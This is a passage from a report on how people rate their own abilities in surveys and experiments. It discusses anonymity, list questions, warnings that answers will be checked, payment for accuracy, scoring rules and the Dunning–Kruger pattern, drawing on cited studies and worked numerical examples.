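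That review compares average scores, so it can't show whether individual answers were more accurate. A study by Kreuter, Presser and Tourangeau checked people's answers about their academic performance against records. *Sensitive Questions in Online Surveys* (Diekmann, Höglinger and Jann, 2012) reports that, in this study, 83% of those with a poor grade average denied it in a telephone interview, compared with 62% online. Among those who had received an unsatisfactory grade, 33% denied it by telephone and 20% online. Removing the interviewer evidently made answers more accurate, but most people with a poor average still denied it.

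### Anonymous people may take less care

A promise of anonymity removes a reason to lie, but it can also make people answer less carefully, because nobody can hold a careless answer against them. In *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports*, Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) object that when anonymous respondents admit to more, researchers have often taken this as proof of honesty without checking whether the answers were more accurate.

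They found that complete anonymity made self-reports less accurate. Accuracy could fall even if anonymity didn't make answers more flattering or more embarrassing overall.

If a survey asks how many websites people visited last week, someone who answers without thinking may guess too high or too low. Such errors make individual answers less accurate, but they could largely cancel out in the average across many people.

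Extra noise like this would seriously weaken a self-assessment study. If accurate self-ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 point would lower the correlation between ratings and true levels from 1 to 0.83. Doubling the noise's standard deviation would lower the correlation to 0.60, although the average rating would hardly change.

Random errors widen the range of answers, but Lelkes and colleagues also found a kind of carelessness that can narrow it. Anonymous participants more often chose the same option for one question after another, which is a common sign of satisficing. Someone who thinks about ten skills separately might give themselves anything from a 4 for drawing to a 9 for punctuality, while someone who wants to finish the form might answer 7 for all ten.

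If many anonymous respondents give themselves a 7 or an 8 for every skill, their ratings will cluster more tightly than named ones, even though nobody is trying to look modest and nobody's self-knowledge has changed. A researcher who promised anonymity to get people to use the whole scale could end up with a narrower range. Repeating one number always removes the difference between a person's stronger and weaker skills. Its effect on differences between people depends on which numbers they repeat, because a person who gives ten 5s still differs from a person who gives ten 9s.

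### Why cheats are different

A result in *The impact of anonymity on responses to sensitive questions* (Ong and Weiss, 2000) seems to contradict this. Ong and Weiss gave a questionnaire to 155 undergraduates and had outside evidence of whether 79 of them had cheated. Of those who had cheated, 25% admitted it when promised confidentiality and 74% when the questionnaire was anonymous. Telling students that the behaviour was common, or that it was rare, had no effect.

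This comparison is limited because it covers only people who had cheated. For them, yes is always the right answer, so anything that makes people say yes more often will look like an improvement in accuracy. To show that anonymous answers were more accurate overall, the researchers would also need to know how many innocent students said yes. Carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the result, because people who tick yes or no at random would admit to cheating about half the time, well below 74%. The percentages come from at most 79 people, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is very large.

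The two sets of results are compatible if anonymity makes people more honest but less careful. Students who have cheated know it, and they hide it mainly because they fear the consequences. Anonymity removes that fear. Hardly anyone would be ashamed to say how many websites they visited last week, but remembering the number takes some effort, and anonymity removes a reason to make it.

When people rate their own ability, they may want to look good, and they also have to search their memory and compare themselves with some standard. Suppose everyone's rating would be exactly right except for the desire to look good and random noise. The expected squared error is then the square of the points added by that desire, plus the variance of the noise. The figures below are invented.

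| | Points added by image motive | Standard deviation of noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Anonymous, same care | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Anonymous, less care | 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

Both anonymous groups give less flattering self-ratings than the named group, but only one group's ratings are more accurate. Researchers can't tell which row describes a real survey without a criterion to check each person's rating against. Anonymity makes this difficult, because comparing a person's answer with their record requires knowing whose answer it is. Researchers can use a code to match forms to records, but participants may then doubt that they are anonymous.

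### Hiding an answer in a list

List questions protect privacy better than a promise of anonymity. The researcher randomly splits people into two groups and shows the first a list of, say, four statements. People report how many are true of them, without saying which. The second group sees the same four statements plus a sensitive one. If the first group averages 2.1 and the second 2.3, the sensitive statement is true of about 20% of people, assuming everyone counts honestly. People reveal their own answers only if none or all of the statements are true of them.

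Coffman, Coffman and Ericson (2017), in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment*, compared lists with direct questions in an online experiment. The estimated share of people who were not heterosexual was 65% higher with lists, even though the direct question was already private and anonymous. Lists made no significant difference for seven of eight harmless statements, so they don't simply inflate every answer. Apparently, people still concealed a good deal when they were only promised anonymity.

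Lists can also reduce flattering claims, which is closer to what more accurate self-ratings would require. In *Social Desirability Bias in Voter Turnout Reports*, Holbrook and Krosnick found that fewer people in a national telephone survey claimed to have voted when they could answer through a list. Online surveys of turnout have had mixed results, which may depend on how researchers design the lists.

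A list could help show whether modesty keeps people off 9 and 10. The extra statement could be "I would rate my driving at 9 or 10 out of ten". If the list gave a clearly higher share than a direct question, some people must have been hiding a high opinion of themselves. But the method needs a lot of people because the harmless statements add noise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of one statement, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points in either direction. The method also gives only a percentage for the whole group, not a rating for each person, so researchers can't use it to correlate self-ratings with a criterion.

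### Warning people that someone will check

Instead of promising anonymity, researchers can tell people that any lies will be detected. Psychologists call this the bogus pipeline when the threat is empty, as when they attach people to a fake lie detector. Smokers who would like to pass as non-smokers may still admit to smoking if they think they would otherwise be caught lying.

In *Experiments to Reduce the Over-Reporting of Voting*, Hanmer, Banks and White (2013) surveyed 2,517 Americans online in November 2010 about whether they had voted in that month's elections. Some people got the standard question, while others first read that public records show who voted and that the researchers would check them. The researchers did check, and among people with no record of voting, 24.8% of those asked the standard question claimed to have voted, compared with 17.2% of those who read the warning.

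Unlike most work on anonymity, this experiment also covers people who had no reason to lie, in this case the voters. The warning raised the share of answers that matched the records from 85.5% to 89.6% across voters and non-voters together. It did not make people more likely to abandon the survey or skip the question. A gentler version, which mentioned only that some people who say they voted did not, had a smaller effect that could be due to chance.

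Hanmer and colleagues expected the warning to make lying more embarrassing and to give people who were unsure whether they had voted a reason to search their memory harder. The second effect would be an advantage over anonymity, which may reduce lying but also lead people to put less effort into their answers. But about one in six non-voters still claimed to have voted after reading the warning, perhaps because they think of themselves as voters and thought the question was about that.

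A warning that answers may be checked is also easier to interpret for voting than for a self-rating. People either voted or didn't, so they and the researchers both know what a false answer would be. Someone who rates their cooking a 7 is hard to prove wrong. Researchers can only give them the warning if there is a test, and then the person has to guess which test score matches a 7.

### Signing your name to a rating of your own ability

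Most of this evidence concerns whether people engaged in a particular behaviour. People can far more easily make sincere mistakes when rating their ability, and anonymity can't remove those mistakes.

*The effects of rating purpose and anonymity on self-ratings* (Arnaut, 1983) tested whether anonymity makes self-ratings more accurate. Employees of the United States Marshals Service rated themselves on 66 kinds of job-related knowledge and skill, and on their overall performance. Some had to sign their names and others stayed anonymous. The instructions also gave different purposes for the ratings: administration, research, or finding out what training people needed. Each employee's supervisor also rated them.

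Employees rated themselves just as generously whether or not they signed their ratings. But they rated themselves lower when the purpose was training, where admitting a weakness might bring them help. Their ratings were generally higher than their supervisors' and varied less, as is common in self-ratings. The supervisors could have been too harsh or have seen too little of the work, so their ratings may not be accurate. The anonymity result also covers only average ratings.

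Students in one study gave their own essays lower grades when they expected to defend those grades. Sedikides, Herbst and colleagues (2002), in *Accountability as a Deterrent to Self-Enhancement*, asked undergraduates to write a short opinion essay, for example on whether the United States should explore Mars, and then to grade it on qualities such as clarity, style and logic. In the first experiment, 41 students expected to spend ten minutes justifying their grades to a prize-winning graduate student of logic and English composition. Another 36 believed that nobody could trace their grades. On a scale from 1 to 9, the students who expected to justify their grades gave themselves 6.31 on average, compared with 6.82 for those who believed they were anonymous.

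A later experiment with 150 students separated the effect of having to justify a grade from the effect of being identifiable. One group would have to defend their grades by name, a second would have to justify them anonymously in writing, and a third was anonymous and didn't have to justify anything. The grades ran from 1 (F) to 11 (A).

| | Average grade | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|
| Must justify, named | 7.21 | B− |
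| Must justify, anonymous | 7.94 | B |
| Need not justify, anonymous | 8.27 | B |

Only the named students differed clearly from the rest. Having to write a justification made no reliable difference if it was anonymous. Sedikides and colleagues conclude from a further experiment that identifiable people expect to be evaluated, and so start to think about their weaknesses. A follow-up, *How does accountability reduce self-enhancement?*, supports the claim that they think about their weaknesses.

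This design leaves out people who give their names but don't have to justify anything, which is roughly the position of the marshals who signed their forms. Perhaps a signature matters mainly when an awkward conversation will follow. The two studies differ in almost everything else, including how well people knew the work they were rating. A student who has just finished an essay may be easier to sway than a marshal who has done a job for years and already has a settled opinion of it.

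Anonymity raised self-ratings in the essay experiments, so removing names won't necessarily correct inflated ratings. In Bonn, by contrast, people claimed more success in front of an audience, but that audience couldn't question them. Sedikides and colleagues compared the essay groups with one another and not with an independent mark, so we can't tell whether the named students were more accurate or had just lost confidence in good essays.

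Similar doubts apply to an experiment reported in *Social desirability, anonymity, and Internet-based questionnaires* (1999). People who answered anonymously scored lower on a scale that detects flattering answers, which suggests they were more candid. But they also described themselves more favourably than named participants did, reporting higher self-esteem and less social anxiety. Anonymity may have freed them from having to seem modest, or it may have let them exaggerate without fear of contradiction.

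Research on self-ratings at work gives more support to checking than to anonymity as a way of making them accurate. *Self and Superior Assessment* (Fisher and Russ, 1986) reports that people's ratings of themselves usually differ widely from their bosses' ratings of them. In one study it describes, 65% of junior supervisors rated their own performance as outstanding or highly satisfactory, while their bosses put only 23% of them in those categories. It also summarises a review by Mabe and West, which found that self-ratings of ability agree better with supervisors' ratings or objective measures when people realise that someone may compare the two, when they have experience of rating themselves, and when they compare themselves with others instead of with an absolute standard. *Effects of the Purpose of the Appraisal and Expectation of Validation* (Farh and Werbel, 1985), a field experiment,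 likewise found that the generosity of self-appraisals depended on whether people believed that someone might check them.

*Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* reports that employees' self-ratings were neither inflated nor squeezed into a narrow range when collected under the conditions that Mabe and West had found most favourable. The ratings also agreed to some extent with supervisors' ratings, though some of that agreement may be a halo effect, in which a good general impression of someone raises their rating on everything. The conditions were applied together, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from employees expecting their ratings to be checked. But it suggests that a narrow range of self-ratings isn't a fixed feature of how people see themselves at work.

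## Does paying for accuracy change what people say about themselves?

Researchers can also pay people to be accurate. Payment doesn't require an audience, and it can reward care as well as honesty. But researchers can't pay for an accurate "seven out of ten" until the number refers to something they can check, for example by asking people how many of ten test questions they answered correctly.

Paying people for accuracy changes the question as well as the motive. "Seven" now means seven correct answers, so people no longer have to decide whether a 7 is good or just good enough. If their answers then become more accurate, the clearer question may be the reason. To isolate the effect of money, researchers have to ask everyone the same question and pay only a random half of them for accuracy.

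### One belief, two best answers

The best answer also depends on how the payment is calculated. Suppose a student has just taken a ten-question test in which several questions required a formula she may have misremembered. She thinks there is a 40% chance that she scored 9, a 30% chance that she scored 6 and a 30% chance that she scored 5. One researcher offers her €10 for stating her exact score. Another offers €10 minus 20 cents times the square of her error. The table shows her expected earnings.

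| Answer | Prize for the exact score | Penalty on the squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | €3.00 | €8.66 |
| 6 | €3.00 | €9.22 |
| 7 | €0.00 | €9.38 |
| 9 | €4.00 | €8.50 |

She should answer 9 under the exact prize because that is the score she thinks most likely. The squared penalty favors the average of the scores she thinks possible, which is 6.9, so under that rule she should answer 7, even though she is certain that she didn't score 7. Both answers are honest, but switching from the exact prize to the squared penalty would lower her self-rating by two points without changing what she believes.

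Most people's beliefs are probably less lopsided than hers. If a person's belief follows a bell curve, the most likely score is also the average one, so both rules reward the same number, the shrunken estimate. That estimate already allows for the person's uncertainty, and payment therefore gives people no reason to stop shrinking. Payment may even narrow the range of answers, if people who used to report their first impression now think about how far to trust it.

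Researchers can also offer a choice of bets. In the matching probabilities method, a person states their chance of finishing in the top half on a test, and a computer then draws a number between 0% and 100%. If the draw is no higher than the stated chance, the person wins a prize if they finished in the top half. If the draw is higher, they enter a lottery that pays the same prize with the probability drawn.

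Suppose someone believes their chance is 60%. If they say 80% and the computer draws 70%, they have to bet on themselves when the lottery offered better odds. If they say 40% and the computer draws 50%, they get the lottery when betting on themselves was better. Over all possible draws, the truthful answer of 60% gives them the best chance of the prize, at 68%, but saying 40% or 80% still gives them 66%. The method also measures a probability rather than a level, so someone sure of being just above the middle and someone sure of being the best should both say 100%.

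### A reward that pulls answers to the middle

Under squared penalties, a stated probability of 50% earns the same amount whatever happens, so people who dislike risk may move their answers towards it. *The Binarized Scoring Rule* proposes keeping the prize fixed and letting accuracy change only the chance of winning it. Anyone who wants the best chance of winning should then tell the truth, however they feel about risk.

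Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this rule on students in Pittsburgh with a question they could hardly get wrong. The researchers picked a red or a blue urn at random, told the students the chance that it was red, and asked them to state that chance. The prize was $8. If the chance of red was 80%, the students' chances of winning were as follows, in per cent.

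| Stated chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| 90 | 99 | 19 | 83 |
| 80 | 96 | 36 | 84 |
| 70 | 91 | 51 | 83 |
| 60 | 84 | 64 | 80 |
| 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Explaining the reward in detail nearly doubled the rate of wrong answers. Students who saw their chances of winning if red and if blue gave a wrong answer 41.5% of the time, and 85% of them did so at least once in ten rounds. Students who learned only that the truth would give them the best chance of winning were wrong 21.7% of the time.

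Many of the extra errors were towards the middle. When the true chance wasn't 50%, 28% of answers moved towards 50% among students who saw the figures, compared with 6% among those who didn't. Answering 70% when the true chance is 80% lowers the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, but raises the chance of winning on a blue urn from 36% to 51%, which students may have thought worthwhile. One student explained that answering 50% guaranteed a three-in-four chance of the prize whichever urn came up.

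Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the cause, because more risk-averse students were no more likely to answer wrongly. Confusion explains part of the effect. A calculator that worked out the overall chance removed the bias towards the centre, although 40% of answers were still wrong when the true chance wasn't 50%. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the bias in the original data.

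The rule can distort self-assessments too. Danz and colleagues had men and women estimate how they ranked in a contest. When participants didn't see the detailed figures, men were more overconfident than women, as in the earlier experiment the researchers were repeating. When participants saw the figures, their answers moved towards the centre and the difference between men and women disappeared. A researcher who used only the second version would have concluded that men and women were equally confident.

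Some of the drift to the middle may have little to do with payment. Crosetto, Filippin and colleagues (2020) found a similar pull in paid reports of beliefs, and neither the payment rule nor hedging could explain it. The middle of these scales is 50%, so the same bias would pull self-ratings towards 5 and could make paid answers cluster there instead of around the usual 7.

Complicated rules for rewarding accuracy may not be worth the trouble. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which such rules, despite their theoretical advantages, did not always produce better data than asking people what they thought without paying them.

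### A hundred dollars for knowing your score

Low scorers usually overestimate themselves the most. They might know they did badly but not want to admit it, in which case paying them for accuracy should make them more candid. Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues tested this with two experiments on payment in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008).

For the first, they gave 46 competitors at a gun club shooting competition a ten-question test on firearms and gun safety. The competitors averaged 34 years' experience with guns. They marked how confident they were in each answer, from 25% for a pure guess to 100%. Everyone received $5, and some, chosen at random, could double this if their average confidence came within 5% of their score.

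The competitors' average confidence was 28 percentage points too high, and they thought they had answered about two more questions correctly than they had. Offering an extra $5 did not make them more accurate. Among the low scorers it seemed to increase overconfidence, though the evidence was weak on the measure used to decide who got the money.

Five dollars may be too little to overcome someone's pride, so the next experiment offered up to $100. Fifty-seven students took a test of 20 logic questions. After the test, the researchers told some of them that they would win $100 for estimating their score exactly and $30 for coming within 5%, or one question. The experimenter showed them the banknotes. By then the students couldn't change their performance to fit their estimate.

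Nobody won the $100, and only two students won the smaller prize. The students overestimated their scores by 1.4 questions on average. Students who could win money were not clearly more accurate than the rest, and the low scorers didn't respond to the offer any differently from the others.

Ehrlinger and colleagues conclude that low scorers really can't tell how badly they have done. The result is strong evidence that money doesn't make people good at judging themselves, but weaker evidence that it has no effect. The published figures imply that individual errors had a standard deviation of about 3.4 questions. If about half of the students could win money, the experiment could easily have missed a one-question improvement. The incentive was also weaker than the $100 prize suggests, because with errors that large, even a student with no bias would have had only about a one-in-eight chance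 of naming the exact score. That made the prize worth about $12 on average.

In a third experiment, some of the 42 students expected a professor to interview them about their answers. If anything, these students became slightly more confident. In the essay experiments by Sedikides and colleagues, students had given themselves lower grades when they expected to defend those grades. But the professor was going to ask about the reasoning behind the test answers, not about the self-assessments, so the students in this experiment had less reason to worry about overrating themselves.

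Low scorers may still want to think well of themselves even if paying them for accuracy doesn't correct their self-ratings. Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015), in *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, gave people a task involving visual puns, then varied how relevant the task seemed to them before asking how well they had done. Low scorers overestimated themselves less when the task seemed less relevant. The two results are compatible if people have convinced themselves that they did well, because a reward for accuracy then makes them report that mistaken belief.

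### How much does a small exaggeration cost?

Payment can restrain the wish to look good only if exaggerating costs enough. Suppose that each extra point a person claims is worth 20 cents to them in pride or approval, and that the researcher deducts 10 cents times the square of the error. Exaggerating by *e* points brings in 20*e* cents and costs 10*e*² cents. The difference is largest when *e* is 1, so this person will still add a point. In general, if each point is worth *b* and the penalty is *k* times the squared error, then

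*best exaggeration = b / (2k)*

Doubling the penalty halves the exaggeration but never removes it, because the first small step away from the truth costs almost nothing.

Some experiments have used very small penalties. Clark and Friesen (2003), in *Rational Expectations of Own Performance*, had 239 students in New Zealand compete in one-minute rounds at two tasks. In one they decoded five-letter words, and in the other they searched a spreadsheet for its highest hidden value. Before each set of ten rounds, the students predicted how many they would win. Most of them earned points for accuracy:

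*points = 5 − (predicted wins − actual wins)² / 20*

Each point, out of a maximum of 100, raised the chance of winning NZ$30 instead of NZ$8 in a draw at the end by one percentage point, so it was worth 22 cents. A prediction that was wrong by two rounds therefore cost about 4 cents. Someone who valued each extra claimed win at 20 cents would have had reason to exaggerate by nine rounds.

Clark and Friesen compared students who earned points for accuracy with others who made the same predictions without a reward. The reward made no noticeable difference to the average error or the spread of errors, but there was little general exaggeration for it to remove. In the contests where they made this comparison, the average prediction was never off by more than three quarters of a round, although some individuals were off by as many as six. In the contests with a fixed standard to meet, students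 often predicted too few wins.

Paying people for accurate predictions creates another problem, because they can change their performance to match what they predicted. A student who predicted four wins could lose on purpose after her fourth. Clark and Friesen prevented this by making every win worth two points, more than a student could gain by losing a round to match her prediction. They found no sign that paid students tried less hard.

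People could use the same trick in memory tests. *Reducing cheap talk?* (Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf, 2025) describes how someone could memorise only the first six words on a list, predict with certainty that they will recall those and no others, and earn the full reward for accurate predictions. This would look like excellent self-knowledge, but the person would have made the prediction come true by choosing what to memorise.

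To avoid this, Bröder and colleagues paid everyone more for each additional word recalled. In each of two experiments, about 130 people studied 60 words and stated their chance of recalling each one, from 0% to 100%. A randomly chosen half could also win or lose up to 5 cents per word, depending on how accurate their prediction was.

Paying for accuracy made people more confident but did not make them remember more. In the first experiment, the average prediction was 38% without payment for accuracy and 50% with it, but both groups recalled a little under 40% of the words. In the second, the average prediction rose from 44% to 53% with payment, and both groups recalled about 44%. The people paid for accuracy were slightly better at telling which words they would remember in the first experiment, but the second did not clearly show this improvement.

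The payment rule was imperfect because it rewarded extreme answers. Someone with a 60% chance of recalling a word would earn most on average by saying 100%, and someone with a 40% chance by saying 0%. But this should have pushed low predictions down as well as high ones up, so it doesn't readily explain why the average rose. Bröder and colleagues suggest that the prospect of winning puts people in a good mood, which makes them optimistic. They cite other experiments in which rewards for accuracy raised confidence, while penalties for inaccuracy lowered it somewhat.

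### People like to bet on themselves

Williams and Gilovich (2008), in *Do people really believe they are above average?*, tested whether people believe their flattering ratings of their own personality traits. Participants could bet that they had scored at least as high on a personality test as another participant chosen at random, or they could bet on a drawing whose odds matched the rank they had claimed. Someone who claimed to beat 70% of the others, for example, could choose a drawing that paid out 70% of the time. Anyone who had exaggerated for show should prefer the drawing. Participants were about equally willing to take either bet, and Williams and Gilovich concluded that they believed their ratings.

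Bets also make it clearer what people mean. In *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?*, Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2009) imagine a man who thinks there is a 45% chance that his IQ is 80, a 45% chance that it is 110 and a 10% chance that it is 115. He has a 55% chance of being above the average of 100, yet his expected IQ is only 97. If someone asks whether he is above average, he could reasonably say yes or no. If they offer him a choice between a prize for being above average and a 50% chance of the same prize, he should bet on himself.

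In their experiment, 129 people took an easy quiz of logic and maths puzzles and made three such choices for $10 each. One test of overconfidence was whether more than 60% of them thought they had at least an even chance of being in the top 30%. If exactly 60% think so and half of them are right, those who are right fill the whole top 30%. A larger share would mean that some people had overrated themselves. The researchers found no clear evidence of overconfidence by this standard, even though many people bet on themselves.

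These conclusions all depend on people choosing the bet they think is more likely to win. But people may enjoy winning through their own ability more than winning by luck. If so, they will bet on themselves even at slightly worse odds, and researchers will mistake this preference for confidence.

Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2020), in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters*, found a way to measure the preference for betting on oneself. They recruited 610 students in Amsterdam and Munich, who first tried to reproduce ten strings of numbers flashed on a screen. The students then saw three sample questions from a logic quiz and stated their chance of finishing in the top half on it. One group faced the usual matching probabilities method, in which the alternative to betting on the quiz is a lottery. For the other group, the alternative was a bet on their own performance in the number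 task, with the odds adjusted to match the lottery's. These students would be betting on themselves either way, so they had no reason to inflate their answer just to avoid a lottery.

After excluding students for whom the adjustment couldn't work, the researchers compared the average stated chance of finishing in the top half:

| Alternative to betting on the quiz | Average stated chance | Points above 50% |
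|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 64.2% | 14.2 |
| Bet on the number task | 54.5% | 4.5 |

The average should be about 50%, since only half of quiz-takers can finish in the top half. The usual method would make the students seem overconfident by 14.2 points. But 9.7 of those points, or 68%, disappeared when both options were bets on themselves. According to the researchers' model, the preference for betting on oneself raised reported beliefs by about 18%. The 68% is a minimum, because the wish to say something flattering could also have inflated both groups' answers.

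Someone with this preference who believes that their chance is 60% would report about 71%, which would lower their overall chance of winning by only about half a percentage point. A researcher would then record 11 points of overconfidence, even though the person is not overconfident.

The finding also changes what the personality bets might mean. If people like to bet on themselves, someone equally willing to bet on themselves or on a 70% drawing must think their own chance is below 70%. If the preference were as strong as in the quiz experiment, they would put their chance at about 59%. Nobody knows whether the preference is as strong for personality traits, but equal willingness to take either bet no longer proves that people believe their ratings.

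The size of the effect is uncertain. Students may have felt differently about the number task, which they had already finished, than about a quiz still to come. When the same students stated their chances of answering individual questions correctly, the two methods differed by only 3 points. *Belief elicitation when more than money matters* (2019), a draft from the year before, reported 7% instead of 18%, and 27% instead of 68%. Those figures came from an earlier run, which the researchers discarded after a software mistake gave many students wrong information, or none, about their number-task score.

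In a further experiment, Benoît and colleagues gave 196 students a quiz, then told some that they could win money for finishing in the top half and others that they could win money for finishing in the bottom half. Both groups put their chance of being in the top half at about two thirds. If people liked any bet on their own performance, those betting on the bottom half should have exaggerated how badly they had done. The researchers infer that people dislike being paid for failure about as much as they like being paid for success. The result by itself would also fit people who don't care which bet they get, so this inference depends on the first experiment.

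### Paying for answers that nobody can check

Some questions have no criterion, however ingenious the researcher. No test could settle whether someone finds their life meaningful. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposes a way to reward honest answers to such questions by comparing people's answers with one another. Everyone answers the question and also predicts how common each answer will be. An answer then scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

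*score = log (actual share giving the answer / average predicted share)*

People also earn points for accurate predictions, which gives them a reason to predict carefully.

To see why honesty pays, take the question "Are you very patient?" Suppose everyone starts out thinking that either 20% or 40% of people are very patient, and that the two are equally likely. Very patient people count themselves as evidence that patience is common, so they now think 40% is twice as likely as 20%, and predict that 33% of people will say yes. Everyone else counts themselves as evidence that it is less common, and predicts 29%.

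If people answer honestly, the average prediction will be about 30% whichever possibility is true. "Yes" will earn points if the true share is 40% and lose points if it is 20%. Very patient people think 40% is more likely, so they expect to do better by saying yes. The others think 20% is more likely, so they expect to do better by saying no:

| | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
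|---|---|---|
| Very patient people | +0.05 | −0.06 |
| Everyone else | −0.10 | +0.01 |

So very patient people should say yes even though they expect to be in the minority. A rule that rewarded the most popular answer would have given them a reason to say no.

The argument needs strong assumptions: there are many respondents, they start with the same beliefs about how common each answer is, they treat their own answer as evidence about others, and they expect everyone else to be honest. If people think that most impatient respondents will claim to be patient, the true answer may no longer pay the most. *Collective Revelation* adds that results of this type depend on people's views being independent of one another and on everyone knowing how those views are distributed.

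Few respondents will work through the reasoning, so most have to take the researcher's word that honest answers will earn them more. The urn experiment suggests that many people will accept this. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* provides some direct evidence that the method works. In its studies, people saw brand names and scientific terms, a third of them invented, and said which they recognised. The scoring heavily penalised claims to recognise the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

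People who claim to know a brand that doesn't exist are usually bluffing or careless, and a reward for honesty can discourage both. Self-ratings are harder to improve this way. The method rewards the answer a person privately thinks is true, so it can't correct a sincere mistake or a personal way of using the numbers.

### Which errors can money remove?

The person who rated their arithmetic at the start of this report had a true level of 4, believed it was 5, and answered 7. Suppose a researcher pays them for correctly predicting how many of ten sums from the same pool they will solve. Each number then has a fixed meaning, so the 1.5 points from scale use disappear. If the penalty for a wrong prediction is large enough, most of the 0.7 points from the image motive should go too. The payment may also reduce noise by making them search their memory for longer. They will then answer about 5,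 which is still a point above their true level.

A larger prize can correct a mistaken self-rating only if it leads people to find better evidence, for example by trying a few sums in their head before rating their arithmetic. It won't help people who have forgotten their mistakes or can't recognise them, as seems true of many low scorers. It also won't stop people who are unsure of their ability from giving an estimate close to the average, because that answer pays best.

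Defining what each number means probably affects the cluster from six to nine more than paying for accuracy does. In Clark and Friesen's contests, students predicted on average that they would win about four rounds in ten, and their predictions were much the same whether or not they were paid for accuracy.

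## What does compression do to the results of self-assessment studies?

Researchers who compare self-ratings with a test often sort people into quarters by test score and plot each quarter's average rating beside its average score. Low scorers usually overestimate themselves much more than high scorers do, and high scorers may even underestimate themselves. This is the Dunning–Kruger pattern, named after the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger. People with perfect self-knowledge can produce the same pattern just by compressing their ratings into a narrow range, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that the least able know themselves least, though many people read it that way.

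### Two groups with the same averages

Imagine two large groups whose true levels follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. Suppose for now that a researcher can measure those levels perfectly.

Everyone in Group A knows their exact level, but turns it into a rating with this rule:

*report = 7 + (level − 5) / 3*

Someone at level 2 answers 6, someone at level 5 answers 7, and someone at level 8 answers 8.

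The people in Group B, from the earlier shrinkage example, don't have this habit. They know themselves poorly (a τ of 0.5), shrink their estimates towards the average of 5 and then add two points.

| Quarter of the group | Average true level | Average self-rating, A and B | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 2.5 | 6.2 | +3.7 |
| Second | 4.4 | 6.8 | +2.4 |
| Third | 5.6 | 7.2 | +1.6 |
| Top | 7.5 | 7.8 | +0.3 |

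Both groups show a clear Dunning–Kruger pattern, and their plots by quartile would look the same. In each group, people overrate themselves by two points on average, and their ratings rise by a third of a point for each extra point of true level.

The correlation between rating and true level is 1 in Group A but 0.58 in Group B, where people at the same level give different answers. Rounding ratings to whole numbers lowers Group A's correlation to about 0.92, because everyone with a true level between 3.5 and 6.5 reports 7.

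Some researchers instead correlate skill with the size of the overestimate. That correlation is −1 in Group A and −0.82 in Group B, so this measure makes Group A look worse, even though its members know their own skill perfectly.

Taken at face value, the ratings also make self-knowledge look like a by-product of skill. In Group A, only people at level 8 rate themselves at their actual level. Below that, the less able people are, the less accurate their ratings seem.

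### What Kruger and Dunning found

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested undergraduates at Cornell University. In the first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and scored well if their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, meaning they did better than about 12% of the group, but they put their ability to recognise what is funny at the 58th percentile.

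In three more studies, students took a test and then guessed their percentile rank on it.

| Test | Students | Bottom quarter, actual | Bottom quarter, guess | Top quarter, actual | Top quarter, guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

Kruger and Dunning attribute the low scorers' errors in self-assessment to what they call a dual burden. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar makes mistakes, and the same ignorance stops them from noticing the mistakes.

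"Unskilled and Unaware of It" argues that high scorers misjudge their rank for a different reason from low scorers, because they overrate everybody else. On the grammar test, the top quarter judged their own scores quite well, estimating 16.9 right answers out of 20 when they actually had 16.4. A few weeks later these students marked five other people's tests, saw how many mistakes the others had made, and raised their estimates of their own rank. The bottom quarter marked the same tests less accurately and didn't lower their estimates.

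Scale use can't easily explain the low scorers' answers. They said they had 12.9 grammar questions right when they had 9.2, and a number of correct answers means the same thing to everyone. They were either mistaken or pretending, and the later experiment that offered up to $100 for accuracy gives little reason to think they were pretending.

The card puzzles provide the best evidence for the dual burden. Each puzzle showed four cards and a rule, and asked which cards to turn over to test the rule. The bottom quarter of students solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten and thought they had solved 5.5. Half of the students, chosen at random, then spent about ten minutes learning how to test such rules, while the others did an unrelated task. Afterwards, everyone reviewed their own answers and estimated their score again. In the bottom quarter, trained students lowered their estimate from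 5.3 correct answers to 1.0, while untrained students raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3.

I find this convincing for the card puzzles, but they are an unusual test. Untrained students in the bottom quarter correctly judged whether they were right or wrong on only 3.5 of their ten answers, which is worse than chance. They seem to have confidently applied a wrong rule repeatedly. In a 2022 reply to critics in The Psychologist, Dunning writes that the effect is strongest when people hold systematic misconceptions like this. In effect, the students learned from the training that their rule was wrong. Someone who does badly at mental arithmetic because they are slow would learn less from such training, since they probably already know they are slow.

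### Why the errors are lopsided

Kruger and Dunning expected critics to blame regression to the mean. Whenever two measures don't correlate perfectly, people who are extreme on one are on average less extreme on the other, so people with very low scores tend to give themselves ratings that are less low. They answered that regression should affect both ends equally, whereas the bottom quarter's self-ratings were off by nearly four times as much as the top quarter's.

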